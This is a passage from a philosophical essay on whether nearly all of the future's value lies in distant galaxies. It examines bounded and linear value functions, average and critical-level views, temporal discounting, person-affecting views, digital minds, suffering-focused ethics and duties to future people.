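The conclusion depends heavily on k, which sets how many systems it takes to get halfway to the limit. This table shows the results for different values of k, on a scale where using every reachable star well scores 1.

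| Star systems needed to get halfway to the limit | Score of one system | Score of the Milky Way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | almost 1 |
| 1 million | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | almost 1 |
| 100 billion | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 0.5 |
| 10²² | 1.4 × 10⁻²² | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

In the last row, value is close to linear and the thesis holds. In the two middle rows, Earth hardly matters, but our galaxy provides at least half of all possible value, so most other galaxies hardly matter either. Only the first row fits the intuition that common-sense utopia is already very good, which was the reason for wanting a limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that a limit can't be too low either, because if today's world were already close to it, we would have little to gain from a long future.

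Bounded views also have an awkward implication about ordinary risks. On the first row's numbers, a guarantee of ten flourishing star systems has a value of 0.99902, while a 99.9% chance of 10²² of them has an expected value of 0.999. The guarantee is better, so it isn't worth taking a 0.1% risk of extinction to make a flourishing civilisation a billion trillion times larger. Some people will find this as hard to believe as fanaticism.

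### When the rest of the universe counts

So far x has covered only what we do. But if value has a limit, it seems natural to apply that limit to the whole universe, which may already contain a great deal of value. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that the universe is more than 100 times the size of the part we can reach. If life has arisen independently in many places, at least 99% of it should be beyond our influence.

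Suppose others are using 10²⁴ star systems well and k is also 10²⁴, so total value is already 63% of the way to its limit. If we use all our 10²² systems well, we add 0.00366. If we use half of them well, we add 0.00183, or 50.1% as much. One system adds about one part in 10²² of what we could contribute. The value we add is again almost exactly proportional to the resources we use, even though total value has a limit.

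Moorhouse and MacAskill rely on this reasoning to set aside most bounded views. A smooth curve looks straight if we examine a short enough piece of it, and everything humanity could ever do is a very short piece of the universe's total. However, what counts as short depends on k. For the exponential formula, if others are already using B star systems, our contribution is:

gain = exp(−B/k) × [1 − exp(−x/k)]

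B appears only in the first factor, which multiplies the value of all our options by the same number. If k stays at 1.44, a large B makes the total value we could add extremely small, but our first star system still provides half of that total, however large the rest of the universe is.

The reply from large worlds therefore works only for some curves, such as V = x/(x + 1), which levels off more slowly than the exponential curve. With V = x/(x + 1) and 10²⁴ systems in the background, half our resources would give us 50.2% of our possible contribution. The reply fails for the exponential curve with a low k. It also fails for the hyperbolic tangent, which *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions as an example, because that function levels off exponentially too.

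Someone could defend an easygoing bounded view by choosing one of these curves, but the view would then give extreme weight to losses. A civilisation that makes the universe worse has a negative x in the formula. Without the shared factor, a loss of one star system's worth of good has a value of −1, a loss of ten has a value of −1,023, and a loss of a hundred has a value of about −10³⁰. No gain has a value above 1, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing ten systems' worth would outweigh any possible gain.

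### Averages in a large world

Tarsney and Thomas prove a similar result for views that don't add up wellbeing. On the average view, a world's value is the average wellbeing of everyone in it. Variable-value views multiply that average by a factor that rises with population size but levels off, so they resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. On both kinds of view, huge numbers of people seem to matter less.

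In one example, ten billion people have a wellbeing of 1. We can raise everyone to 2, or leave them at 1 and create new people with a wellbeing of 1.5. On the total view, creating new people is better if we create more than about 6.7 billion. On the average view, raising everyone to 2 is always better, because no number of new people can lift the average above 1.5.

This changes once we include people and animals whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose there are Z of them, with an average wellbeing of c, and we add n people with a wellbeing of w. The average rises by:

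n × (w − c) / (Z + n)

If Z is much larger than n, the denominator hardly changes as n grows, so the gain is almost proportional to n. Each new life counts for w − c, as on a critical-level view with c as the critical level. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, with a large enough background, the average view and variable-value views rank options as this critical-level view does. In the example, if we create a trillion people and the background has an average wellbeing of zero, about 3.4 billion background lives are enough to make creating people the better option on the average view.

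They estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates over the past 500 million years. To test how such background populations affect the case for preventing existential catastrophe, they imagine a present generation of ten billion people with a wellbeing of 1, and 10¹⁷ future people with a wellbeing of 2 who will exist only if we avoid a catastrophe that is 50% likely. With no background population, the average view says that giving up 2% of everyone's present wellbeing is justified only if it reduces the risk by at least about one percentage point. With 10²⁰ background lives at an average wellbeing of zero, a reduction of one in a billion is enough, the same as on the critical-level view.

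This result doesn't show that the average view fully supports Stein-Perlman's thesis, because the future in the example is confined to Earth. Bostrom's figures give about 10¹⁵ biological human lives per star. If each life has a wellbeing of 2 and the background is 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates with an average of zero, the average would be 1.9 once settlers had filled ten million stars, and filling all the other stars in the universe could raise it only to 2. Earth would contribute little to the average, but so would most of the Milky Way. For value to be nearly linear across all reachable matter, the background has to be much larger than the population we could create, and only other civilisations could make it that large. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident about those civilisations than about the animals.

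Even with enough aliens, adding people could reduce value. If the aliens have an average wellbeing of 3 and our descendants would have 2, each new person lowers the average. Value would still be almost proportional to the number of people, but it would be negative, so it would be best to leave the galaxies empty. We have no idea which case we are in.

Critics have argued that the background population should be counted as smaller, for example by giving simple animals less weight. Tarsney and Thomas reply that even if we weight mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the weighted population is still about 10¹³, a thousand times the number of people alive today. A background of that size makes existential catastrophe much more important on the average view, but it is far too small to make value proportional to the number of galaxies.

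Another suggestion is to consider only the part of the universe our actions can still affect, which excludes the past. Tarsney and Thomas object that people with the same values could then work against each other. Suppose Ann and Bob both want the highest average wellbeing among the people they can still affect. Ann must create either one person now with a wellbeing of 0 or one later with −1. Bob chooses after the first person has died, or just before the second lives, between creating three people with a wellbeing of 5 and one with 6. If Ann creates the person now, Bob ignores that person and creates the one with 6, which gives Ann an average of 3. If she creates the later person, Bob must include the −1, so he creates the three with 5, for an average of 3.5. Ann therefore creates the person with −1, although both she and Bob would have preferred the person with 0 followed by the three with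 5.

Geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism is the one exception among the views they examine. It gives each person a weight that shrinks by a fixed proportion with every step up from the worst off. In a large enough world, this gives absolute priority to people who are worse off. On this view, adding one excellent life that is slightly worse than the best lives elsewhere can also do so much harm that no number of even better lives could make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas reasonably say this "seems crazy".

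The theorems weaken one reason for holding the average view, though they aren't presented mainly as a case against it. People often adopt the average view to avoid saying that enough barely good lives are better than a smaller number of superb ones. But if a large background population has an average welfare of zero, the average view implies that adding enough barely good lives is better than adding the superb ones. It also implies that adding a few miserable lives to a happy background population can be better than adding many good ones.

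### Limiting only our own contribution

Someone who wants common-sense utopia to score well can apply the limit to the difference humanity makes and ignore how much good there is elsewhere, so that the size of the universe doesn't matter. But a plan can then rank higher even though it gives the universe worse prospects.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rest of the universe contains nothing of value and a 50% chance that it contains ten flourishing star systems. We can choose between two plans:

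| | Rest of the universe is empty | Rest of the universe has ten systems |
|---|---|---|
| Steady plan | We add 5, total 5 | We add 5, total 15 |
| Risky plan | We add 16, total 16 | We add 0, total 10 |

The steady plan gives the universe an equal chance of 5 or 15 flourishing systems, and the risky plan gives it an equal chance of 10 or 16. The risky plan is at least as likely to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some, which economists call stochastic dominance. But if we apply the formula only to the systems we add, with one system worth 0.5, the steady plan scores 0.97 and the risky plan scores 0.5.

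Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this as a major problem. It is serious for anyone who wants the world to go well and doesn't mind who brings that about. It matters less to someone who thinks humanity has a special responsibility for its own part of the universe, but they still have to explain why they would choose a worse prospect for everyone.

### Adding up goods and bads

Real civilisations contain bad things as well as good ones, and a bounded view needs a way to combine them. Let v be the function that levels off, with the same shape for bads as for goods. With g units of goods and b units of bads, there are two obvious methods:

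separate aggregation: V = v(g) − v(b)

joint aggregation: V = v(g − b)

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of goods and 1 of bads to a future with 5 units of goods and no bads. Each extra unit adds less value than the last, and the first is worth 0.5. Separate aggregation values the goods and bads separately, then subtracts, so the first future is worth 0.999 − 0.5, or about 0.5, and the second is worth 0.97. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods first, which leaves the first future with 9 units of goods, worth 0.998, and puts it slightly ahead of the second.

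Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate aggregation more natural, but it lets a tiny amount of bad determine whether a future is mostly great. If people used all 10²² reachable star systems well except for one, which was as bad as common-sense utopia is good, the goods would be worth almost 1 and the bads would subtract 0.5. Any further suffering would stop the future from being mostly great. Using their figure of $400 trillion for the world's wealth, this is like people spending four millionths of a cent on something bad and losing half the value of everything they buy.

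Growth is dangerous on such a view. If one part in a thousand of every civilisation's resources went into misery, a civilisation that stayed at home would score 0.5. It would score 0.99 with ten star systems, 0.5 with a thousand, and 0.001 with ten thousand. The ban in Earthly Utopia would then be a sensible precaution. In one way this supports Stein-Perlman, because the score still depends on what happens to distant matter, but the safest way to get a high score would be to leave nearly all of that matter alone.

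The method also requires us to decide what counts as one good or one bad. A happy life that includes a painful week could count as a single good, or as thousands of good moments and some bad ones. This choice makes no difference to the total under joint aggregation, but under separate aggregation it could determine whether a civilisation of happy people is near-best or nearly worthless.

Joint aggregation avoids this, and bads lower the score much less. If 60% of the reachable star systems were paradises and 40% were equally intense hells, the net amount of good would be so large that the future would score almost exactly 1, which many people would find appalling. The score can also depend heavily on a single star system. If a million galaxies of goods exactly cancelled out a million galaxies of bads, the future would be no better than extinction, but adding common-sense utopia around one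 more star would raise the score to 0.5. It seems strange that one star system should make so much difference to a universe that is otherwise full of both bliss and torment.

### Why survival can look like a bad bet

Under both methods, we must also decide whether badness has a limit. If it does, we have little reason not to make a very bad world worse. Suppose a world already has a hundred hellish star systems and nothing good. With separate aggregation and a limit on badness, creating 10²⁰ more hells along with one paradise would improve it, since the paradise adds 0.5 and the new hells subtract almost nothing. With joint aggregation, a 50% chance of cancelling out the existing hells would justify a 50% chance of creating any number of new ones.

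*Beyond Existential Risk* reaches the same conclusion by imagining that all the resources of the solar system support huge numbers of beings in excruciating pain. Ten times as many tortured beings seems roughly ten times as bad, though ten times as many flourishing people may not seem ten times as good. Badness therefore seems to have no limit, even if goodness does, because any hell can be made twice as bad by making it larger.

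This makes humanity's survival look dangerous. Say common-sense utopia is close to the upper limit, with a score of about 1, and an equally intense hell around one star scores −1. A hell around every reachable star would score −10²². If q is the chance that survival leads to that cosmic hell, and everything goes wonderfully otherwise, then:

value of survival = (1 − q) × 1 − q × 10²²

This is negative if q is more than about one in 10²². Nobody could reasonably be that confident that our descendants will never create such a place, so painless extinction now would have a higher expected value than survival. (Moorhouse and MacAskill mention an exception. If aliens would settle our part of the universe after us and were more likely to create a hell, our survival might still be worthwhile.)

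The argument is valid, but anyone who adopted a bounded view to escape fanaticism has good reason to be suspicious of it. They wanted to stop tiny chances of enormous good from deciding everything, but the argument gives that same power to tiny chances of enormous suffering. It also leaves out the option of surviving while limiting how much harm anyone can do. If a ban kept civilisation within the solar system, the worst outcome would score about −1, and survival would be worthwhile as long as the chance of hell was below 50%. On this view, the bargain that Stein-Perlman's wiser people would call the greatest catastrophe ever might be one of the best options available.

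The bounded views that clearly avoid his thesis have a low limit, apply it only to the difference humanity makes, and aggregate goods and bads jointly. On those views, a common-sense utopia can be mostly great, even without using most galaxies. Defenders of these views have to accept that a plan can be better even if it gives the universe worse prospects, and that one star system can make up for the rest of a universe. They also have to choose between a lower limit on badness and a strong case for extinction. A view that puts an exponential limit on the value of the whole universe also avoids the thesis, but it is extremely averse to losses.

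Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are unlikely to be right. That seems fair as a comparison among the bounded views they consider, but it doesn't show that linear views are correct, because their fanaticism is also a serious problem. Someone who is certain that a guaranteed common-sense utopia beats a 0.001% chance of any outcome, however good, could reasonably keep that judgement while admitting that they don't yet have a good theory that fits it. How much weight to give each kind of view is a further question.

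### If the universe is infinite

An infinite universe causes trouble for nearly all of these views. If the universe already contains infinite value, we can't compare outcomes by adding up their total value, so the share argument has to count only the region we can affect. Setting a limit on the value of the whole universe also causes trouble, because infinitely many good lives elsewhere could already have reached that limit and left us with nothing to add.

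Tarsney and Thomas see a possible advantage for views based on averages. Their theorems describe the limit as the background population grows, and an infinite background population might put us exactly at that limit. We could then use the matching critical-level view to compare our options and ignore everyone else. But that view takes its critical level from the average wellbeing of the background population, and they acknowledge that an infinite population may not have a definite average. Suppose infinitely many people have a wellbeing of 1 and infinitely many have −1. If we count them alternately, the average is 0, but if we count two happy people for every unhappy one, we never run out of either and the average is one third.

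We might also be able to create infinite value ourselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a utilitarian might then care mainly about the probability of succeeding. The utilitarian would try the most promising method first, so each extra galaxy would add less to that probability than the one before. A linear view would then behave much like a bounded one. But if one of the methods worked, it might make sense to say that two galaxies could produce twice as much infinite value as one, and value would again grow in proportion to resources.

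## Which lives, times and places count

Even if value adds up, we still have to decide what to include in the sum. The calculation of Earth's share assumes that a good life counts equally whenever and wherever someone lives it, that people who will exist only if we create them count too, and that enough happiness can make up for suffering. Many people reject at least one of these assumptions. Some of their views imply that nearly all the value is on Earth. Others imply that it is still in distant galaxies, but that we should want something different to happen there.

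### A small discount over millions of years

Economists compare present costs with future benefits by using a discount rate. The standard formula comes from Frank Ramsey, and Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, explains its parts:

r = δ + η × g

Here g is the rate at which consumption grows, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Neither is a reason to care less about future wellbeing, since a rich person's happiness counts as much as anyone else's. The other term, δ, is the rate of pure time preference, which gives wellbeing less weight simply because it comes later.

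Suppose δ is 0.01% a year, which takes only 1% off the value of anything a century away. Light needs 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, so nothing we send there could do any good sooner. By then the weight of a good life has fallen to:

e^(−0.0001 × 2,500,000) = e^(−250) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹

If all 10⁵⁸ digital lives in Bostrom's estimate were lived in Andromeda, they would together count for far less than a billionth of one life today.

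This rate, 0.01% a year, removes other galaxies from the calculation, but more than 99.99% of the discounted value still lies beyond Earth. We can calculate this with the extended version of Tarsney's formula because a pure discount has the same mathematical effect as a constant risk of extinction. About 99% of the discounted value arises in the first 100,000 years of settlement, when settlers travelling at 10% of the speed of light would be at most 10,000 light-years away. Most of the value would therefore depend on our part of the Milky Way.

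Higher discount rates concentrate the value on Earth. At the 1.5% a year that the climate economist William Nordhaus uses, only about three parts in a billion of the value lie beyond Earth, and about 99% of the total comes within three centuries.

Bostrom thought his conclusion about unused stars could survive some discounting, but Greaves and MacAskill (2021) call a zero discount rate "near-essential" to their case for giving priority to the far future in *The case for strong longtermism*. Lives across the whole reachable universe would keep much of their weight only if the rate were minuscule. Reaching half of the available galaxies takes 30 billion years even at the speed of light, and a good life that far in the future keeps half its weight only if the rate is about two billionths of a percent a year.

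Most moral philosophers think the rate should be zero. Mogensen quotes John Rawls, a prominent critic of utilitarianism, who saw no grounds for such discounting, and Simon Caney, who argues that a person's place in time doesn't make their needs any less pressing. The effect of discounting over long periods supports their view. At 1.5% a year, a life 1,000 years away has about one three-millionth of the weight of a life now. A medieval king using that rate could have justified saving one subject even if it led to two million deaths today.

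People are often impatient about their own lives, but Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) explains why that doesn't settle whether to discount benefits across lives. If satisfying people's preferences is what matters, a person's wish to have something good sooner counts, even if it is irrational. But when the later benefit would go to someone else in another century, no single person has a preference between the two dates that we could respect.

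A better argument for discounting is that impartiality requires too much sacrifice. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that without pure time preference, the present generation might have to save at least two thirds of its income, which he found unacceptable. However, we could limit the sacrifices morality requires without claiming that later people's happiness matters less. The sacrifice may also be small here, because the sunlight that falls on Earth is only about 5 parts in 10³⁰ of the reachable starlight. A controller could leave all of that sunlight for the people on Earth and still use almost everything else for the future.

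### Caring more about people near to us

Mogensen thinks Caney's argument overlooks partiality. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't believe that other people have a lower moral status. Similarly, we might care most about our children, less about our grandchildren, and even less about each later generation. Mogensen calls this "discounting for kinship".

The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harms. Mogensen replies that they seem to matter even then. You might think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but not if the one is your own child. Another difficulty is that the distant future will be full of other people's descendants, and kinship gives you no reason to care less about a stranger born in 3000 than about a stranger alive now. Mogensen suggests considering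 the world community as a whole instead, since every future human will be descended from it.

Even so, Mogensen thinks the discount must level off. If we value one of ourselves above 500 distant descendants, we should be willing to do the same with 500 living strangers, because a descendant is surely no less important to us than a stranger. If no one on Earth counts as a stranger, we can imagine discovering humans on another planet. He finds it plausible that a descendant's weight should never fall below 1/500 of our own.

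A discount that levels off barely weakens the thesis. The sunlight that reaches Earth over the next thousand years is about one part in 2 × 10³⁶ of the total supply. If we weight everything after that at 1/500, that sunlight still makes up only about one part in 4 × 10³³ of the weighted total.

Partiality also concerns what particular people may or should care about, rather than which future is impartially better. Mogensen suspects that we must be somewhat partial to closer relatives, but that most of the partiality we ordinarily accept is optional. For example, a parent is allowed, but not required, to buy an expensive present rather than buy a cheap one and donate to charity. Someone could accept all this and still agree with Stein-Perlman about where most of the value lies.

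### People who might never exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Creating a happy person is not in itself an improvement, since nobody would have missed out if that person had never existed. If humanity died out painlessly and left the galaxies empty, only people who were alive then or had lived earlier would lose anything. The view therefore removes the main reason for filling the galaxies with people.

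"Narrow" versions of the view cannot compare two futures that contain different people. Greaves and MacAskill find this implausible, because almost any major policy changes who meets whom and therefore who is born. A government that allowed severe climate change could say that the people living with it centuries later would never have existed otherwise. "Wide" versions avoid this difficulty, known as the non-identity problem, by matching the people in one future with an equal number in the other and comparing how well they live.

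On a wide view, if people will settle the galaxies anyway, it is much better for them to flourish than to live badly, and nearly all the value at stake is still far from Earth. Greaves and MacAskill use this reasoning to argue that shaping a civilisation run by superintelligence can matter enormously even to someone who sees no loss in extinction. But if we are deciding whether distant people exist at all, a wide view gives us no reason to create them.

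Leaving galaxies unused might still be a loss to people alive today. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if none of us will live long enough to use the stars, about six billion people would lose an average of 40 years each in a sudden extinction. He compared that to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. But he thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of radical life extension in our time below 1%. If some of us could live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds, even a 1% chance of that might be astronomically valuable to us.

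That depends on how much good one person can get from a galaxy. Dividing the reachable stars equally among eight billion people would give each person more than a trillion. If wellbeing grew in proportion to resources, the thesis would hold as firmly as it does on the total view. Bostrom admits that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money, but suggests future technology might provide better ways to turn resources into wellbeing.

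Suppose instead that each doubling of a person's energy supply adds the same amount of good, starting from the roughly 100 watts a human body uses. An equal share of the sunlight falling on Earth amounts to about 18 doublings, a share of the Sun's whole output to 49, and a share of all the reachable starlight to 115. Earth could then provide 16% of the possible good and the solar system 42%. Earthly Utopia would therefore fall short of the 50% needed for a mostly-great future, even if its people used all the Sun's energy.

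Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returned to existing people's interests with a less exotic kind of life extension. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, about 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year. At that constant rate a person would live for about another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when:

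(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. It leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer, and Bostrom doesn't treat it as a recommendation. When he includes that option, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Many people wouldn't accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom accounts for this by valuing extra years less the more years someone already has. If we treat both lifespans as certain, his figure for this effect lowers the limit from 97% to about 93%.

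He also considers the view that a human life is like a cup that is full after about 70 years. He suspects that this view appeals to people mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the technology would remove. He cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a year in their current health they would trade for a shorter time in excellent health. Over two thirds would sacrifice a month at most.

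On a person-affecting view, these 1,400-year lives reverse Stein-Perlman's thesis about both time and place. They don't require distant galaxies. Better medicine on Earth would provide nearly all of the benefit, and who receives it would depend on the next few decades. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, so a year's delay would mean about 62 million deaths, or 0.8% of everyone alive. On the total view, a year's delay loses only about one part in five billion of the reachable matter.

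Few people hold a person-affecting view without qualification. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply defending the paper says the view could be one part of a more plausible one. Existing people could also want more caution. Haggstrom, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and in *Full speed ahead* he rejects faster AI development as "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

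### Digital minds

Estimates of how many people could live in the future depend heavily on whether computers can support conscious minds. Greaves and MacAskill give these figures from the researcher Toby Newberry:

| Where people live | Future lives without digital minds | Future lives with digital minds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 10,000 times |
| Solar system | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ | 1,000 times |
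| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ | 1 billion times |

Bostrom shows where such large differences come from. He assumes that one star could supply enough computing power for 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷, so the star could run 10²⁵ digital minds at any one time. He estimates that an average star could support 10¹⁰ biological humans. Digital people could also survive long journeys more easily.

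On the total view, the largest population estimates dominate any calculation of expected value. A one-in-a-billion chance of a Milky Way settled by digital people adds as many expected lives as the certainty of one settled by biological people. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* calls the worldview built on 10⁴⁵ happy digital people "fanciful". Greaves and MacAskill argue that near-certainty that digital consciousness will never exist would be overconfident, because leading theories of mind allow for it and science has found no obstacle to it.

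If only biological lives count, Earth's share is still tiny. On Newberry's figures, Earth would contain one in 10²² of the lives in a settled Milky Way. The galaxy-wide figure of 10³⁶ lives may be too high, however. Greaves and MacAskill say the Milky Way contains well over 250 million rocky planets at a suitable distance from their stars, each able to support trillions of lives. That comes to roughly 10²¹ lives, so reaching 10³⁶ would require most people to live elsewhere, perhaps in artificial habitats. Even if biological people could live only on natural planets, Earth would be one of more than 250 million in our galaxy.

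The thesis would be harder to defend if biological people could never reach other stars. Machines might travel first and raise people on arrival, but this requires another technology nobody has built. If that also proved impossible and digital lives didn't count, nearly all the usable matter would be in our own solar system.

It is harder to decide how to use the matter while we are unsure whether digital minds would be conscious. Using the Milky Way for machines would create a billion times as many lives as using it for biological people if the machines are conscious, and no lives if they aren't. Maximising expected value would favour the machines unless the chance that they are conscious is below about one in a billion. A more cautious controller could give half of the galaxy to biological people. On the total view, that would achieve at least about half of the best possible result whether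 or not the machines are conscious, but it would give up nearly half of the expected lives if digital consciousness is likely.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that it matters whether death is bad in itself, as well as whether digital minds are conscious. If death is bad in itself, shutting down short-lived digital people could be an enormous disaster, even if they had been happy. That makes the treatment of digital minds more important, and most of those minds would be far from Earth.

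### If preventing suffering comes first

Some people think suffering matters much more than happiness. We can represent this with a number k, which is how many units of happiness it takes to make up for one equally intense unit of suffering. If a civilisation devotes a share s of its resources to lives of suffering and the rest to happy ones, then:

value per unit of resources = (1 − s) − k × s

If a civilisation puts a share s of its resources into suffering and the rest into happiness, and suffering counts k times as much as happiness, the result is positive only if s is below 1/(1 + k). If the two count equally, civilisation is worth having as long as s is below half. If k is 1,000, the limit is about 0.1%. If no amount of happiness can make up for suffering, the best possible result is zero, and an empty universe achieves it.

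The thesis about location holds for all of these values of k, because most of the matter that could support suffering is also far from Earth. A trillionth of the reachable starlight is 2 × 10¹⁷ times as much energy as all the sunlight that falls on Earth. If that trillionth supported lives of suffering, ending all suffering on Earth would make almost no difference to the total. The aim becomes to keep suffering out of the galaxies rather than to fill them with happy people.

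Staying at home may not achieve that, because wild animals might already be suffering on other planets and other civilisations might take the galaxies we leave alone. Suppose they would settle 90% of those galaxies and devote 1% of their resources to suffering. If we could settle the galaxies first and keep the others out, we would reduce total suffering as long as less than 0.9% of our own resources went into it. But if no one else would ever arrive and the planets are lifeless, any settlement that created suffering would increase the total.

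Greaves and MacAskill argue that if we expect civilisation to contain more bad than good, reducing the risk of extinction no longer looks like a benefit, but improving the long-run course of a civilisation that will exist anyway still does. Someone who gives priority to suffering therefore has as much reason as anyone to care what a superintelligence does with distant matter.

### Leaving the cosmos untouched

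Some environmentalists might also want most of the reachable universe left alone, but because they value wild places for their own sake, including places with predators and disease. They agree about barren planets with people whose main concern is suffering. But if a planet were full of wild animals, someone concerned with suffering might want to intervene, whereas a preservationist would want us to stay away.

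If untouched nature is valuable in proportion to its extent, nearly all of that value is in other galaxies. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so settling only the Milky Way would leave more than 99.99% of the wilderness untouched. A preservationist could call that a near-best future, but on the total view it would achieve only about one part in 10¹¹ of what was possible. No division of the matter can give both sides 90% of what they want, because each would need 90% of the same matter.

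Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone who thinks a planet of flourishing people is better than barren rock would think a cosmic nature preserve loses most of the possible value. A preservationist has to explain why the rock is valuable when nobody is there to see it and nothing lives on it. They might instead say that we have no right to take it, whatever good we could do with it. That is a claim about duty, and a preservationist who makes it can still admit that the settled universe would be better.

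### Duties towards distant people

Greaves and MacAskill separate claims about value from claims about duty. Axiological strong longtermism is the claim that, in the most important decisions we face today, the options that are near-best overall are also near-best for the far future, and do much more good for it than for the near future. Deontic strong longtermism is the claim that we ought to choose such options. People who reject consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right, can accept the first claim without the second.

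To connect them, Greaves and MacAskill argue that when an enormous amount of good is at stake, we ought to choose a near-best option, as long as this doesn't seriously violate anyone's rights or require a large personal sacrifice. They think many decisions about charity and careers meet these conditions. The principle allows absolute rules, such as a ban on torture. It requires only that less important considerations give way, much as people in wartime may have to give up luxuries or risk their lives.

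They deny that their view would justify atrocities for the sake of the distant future. Rules against such acts may be absolute or close to it, and there will almost always be another way to do a similar amount of good. They say France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

The argument is more convincing for a donor than for the controller of a superintelligence. A donor can choose a different charity without violating anyone's rights, but a controller who decides how to use the galaxies may be making a permanent choice for everyone else. If other people have a right to take part in that choice, the controller can't ignore that right just because the stakes are high.

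A different objection concerns adding up small complaints. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a bystander who can stop a train before it kills an unconscious man, but only by making the passengers slightly late. It seems wrong to let him die, however many passengers there are. Many philosophers conclude that we shouldn't combine minor complaints to outweigh one person's complaint against death. Some of them reject adding up different people's complaints altogether, while others allow it when the complaints are similar enough in seriousness, so that we may save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one from death.

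In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran applies this to tiny probabilities. Suppose 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of a fatal disease. We can either remove their risk with an inexpensive pill or almost certainly cure Arthur, who already has the disease, but not both. The pill would save an expected 5,000 lives. But if we compare people's prospects one at a time, we should cure Arthur, because his complaint about near-certain death is stronger than any other person's complaint about a 0.005% risk.

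We could reply that about 5,000 people will die without the pill, even if we don't know who they are. Curran accepts this reply when the risks are independent. However, an asteroid or a hostile AI would probably kill everyone or no one. In that case, there is a 0.005% chance that all 100 million people die, rather than a near-certainty that about 5,000 do, so every complaint remains weak. Greaves and MacAskill cautiously estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. On Curran's reasoning, that would give each future person only a very weak claim to the money.

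Curran considers a volcano with a 0.05% chance of destroying a city of ten million people. Her reasoning appears to require a government to save one dying patient rather than protect the city, which she agrees would be very hard to accept. She responds by judging a whole programme of disaster prevention instead of a single project. Natural disasters happen often enough that we can expect a long-running programme to save someone. She thinks we can't reasonably expect the same of attempts to prevent the catastrophes that worry longtermists.

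Greaves and MacAskill raise a similar problem with examples such as voting, joining an important protest and fighting in the Second World War. In these cases, one person's contribution gives any other individual only a tiny expected benefit, but contributing can still be a duty. They concede that these examples don't involve giving up the chance to save many identified people, so the examples may not resolve a case like Arthur's.

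Curran's objection concerns what we owe people and leaves open which outcome is better. Even if we extended it to outcomes, it wouldn't obviously refute Stein-Perlman. The train example suggests that many short delays can't outweigh a death, but distant galaxies could contain whole lives, each as important to the person living it as ours are to us. Views that let us add up similarly serious claims could count those lives together. Contractualism, the moral theory behind much of Curran's work, is a greater challenge. It judges actions by whether we can justify them to each person and doesn't rank outcomes, so a contractualist may have no use for the idea of a near-optimal future.

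Her argument also has less force against a controller than against a donor, because it relies on our having very little influence over any particular future person. A controller who could reliably choose between flourishing and misery for the people of a distant galaxy would completely change their prospects, and each of them would have a very strong complaint against misery. But this applies only to people who will exist, since nobody would be there to complain if the controller left the galaxy empty. Curran assumes that the size of the future population is fixed.

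## Why a very good future can fall far short

On a linear view, people could settle every galaxy within reach, live happily in all of them, and still miss most of the value they could have created. If we compare a future with the best possible use of all reachable matter, its score is:

score = share of the resources used × (average value per unit ÷ value per unit in the best use)

A civilisation that used all reachable matter at 10% of the best possible efficiency would score 0.1. One that used 70% of the matter at 70% of the best possible efficiency would score 0.49, just too low to count as mostly great.

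Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on a linear view there must be some most efficient arrangement of matter for producing value, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement could be a planet with a history lasting epochs, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. A civilisation can make up for using matter badly by using more of it if value has a low limit, but not on a linear view, where a near-best future already needs nearly all the matter there is.

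The best arrangement also depends on which moral view is correct. Suppose a certain amount of energy could support either 1,000 lives with a wellbeing of 2 or 10 lives with a wellbeing of 50. On the total view, the large population has a value of 2,000 and the small one 500. On a critical-level view that subtracts 3 from the wellbeing of each life, the values are −1,000 and 470. A controller who filled the galaxies according to the critical-level view would lose three quarters of the possible value if the total view were correct. Following the total view would be worse than leaving the galaxies empty if the critical-level view were correct.

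### How much better the best use could be

*Beyond Existential Risk* uses the name "Extremity of the Best" for the claim that the most efficient use of resources produces far more value per unit than almost all other likely uses. The essay turns this into a precise test. Let D be the probability distribution, on present evidence, of how efficiently future people will use resources if there is no extinction soon. The test compares two parts of D:

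- D° contains only uses at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient use in D.
- D* contains only uses with positive value that are less than 90% as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile of D.

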